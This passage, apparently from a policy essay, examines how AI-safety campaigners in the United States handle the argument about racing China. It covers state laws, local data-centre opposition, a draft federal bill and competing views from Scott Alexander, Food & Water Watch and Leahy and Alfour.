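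Alliances like this one work better for stopping a bill or restricting exports than for writing safety rules. Conservatives who distrusted the technology companies helped defeat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws and supported the chip bills, without having to agree with progressives about what should replace the present system. In the week of the assembly, the House was preparing to vote on another bill both sides could support, to protect households from electricity costs caused by data centres.

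Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, have drafted a bill called the FRONTIER Act that would set federal safety standards for powerful models. It would generally leave states free to enforce laws that are at least as protective, Kasanmascheff reports. The bill is much less restrictive of states than the 2025 moratorium, but it is still a draft.

### States and towns

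Campaigners have had more success in the states than in Washington. California and New York passed safety laws despite warnings about China, so they now have laws to defend when Congress discusses overriding them. A governor can also support a reporting rule without deciding how the country should compete with China.

Local disputes have even less to do with competition with China. A county board considering a data centre has to decide about land, water, noise and electricity. One site would make little difference to the American lead, and a developer who invokes China still has to explain who will pay for the power lines. Food & Water Watch says that campaigns defeated proposed projects worth more than $130 billion in roughly the first seven months of 2026, and that New York enacted a one-year pause on new centres. The $130 billion figure comes from an interested party and may include projects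 that would have failed anyway for lack of money or power.

Local victories do not necessarily make AI safer. A company can build elsewhere, and a town that rejects a data centre has no say over how OpenAI tests its models. Food & Water Watch can still count a cancelled project as a success, because it is mainly concerned with pollution, bills and the power of large companies.

### Should campaigners accept the race?

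Scott Alexander makes the best case for answering the race argument on its own terms. In his Astral Codex Ten post he accepts that the free world should build powerful AI first, but defends safety rules because he estimates that they would cost little. He adds that a small accident could cause a panic and much harsher rules, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did for aviation, so light regulation now might protect the industry. Someone like Johnson can accept this argument without changing his mind about China.

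Alexander also accuses some opponents of inconsistency. They argue that chip controls only make Chinese developers more efficient. But he says they suddenly stop believing this when he asks whether America should make its own developers more efficient by adopting safety rules a hundred times stricter.

Campaigners who argue this way limit what they can ask for. They can easily defend a 30-day test as a minor burden, but not a halt of several years. They may also strengthen the rivalry they hope to calm. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the idea that the United States could hold back a rival by controlling its access to computing power first became popular among people worried about AI alignment. The article blames that idea for helping to shape policy against China. A Chinese official who sees safety advocates lobbying for chip controls may reasonably doubt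 that their proposed treaty is meant to protect China too.

The AI Now Institute and Food & Water Watch reject the race argument because it lets companies treat any complaint as help for Beijing. "Fear becomes a substitute for policy," Food & Water Watch writes. A family worried about its electricity bill should not have to prove that lower bills would preserve a lead in chatbots. The group also asks whether the race would be worth winning if the gains went to a few billionaires. Polls in which majorities prefer safety rules, even if those rules somewhat reduce the American lead, suggest that many voters would be receptive to this approach. But it offers little to conservatives who fear an unrestrained China, and it makes it easier for opponents to portray campaigners as Beijing's allies.

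The disagreement has set campaigns against each other over data centres. Food & Water Watch wants a nationwide pause on new ones, while Leahy and Alfour call a domestic ban "unilateral disarmament", which is close to what the industry says. They argue that companies would build abroad or improve their algorithms instead, and that America would lose computing power it needs for its economy and defence. An industry lobbyist could quote them against Sanders's data centre bill.

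Leahy and Alfour want countries to ban superintelligence without waiting for others. They distinguish it from the chips and present-day models that lead to it, which they consider useful to a country that controls them. They argue that a country would lose nothing by being the first to give up a system that no one could control. Anyone who thinks people could control superintelligence will reject this argument, and those who accept it would still have to decide when a useful model becomes too dangerous to build.
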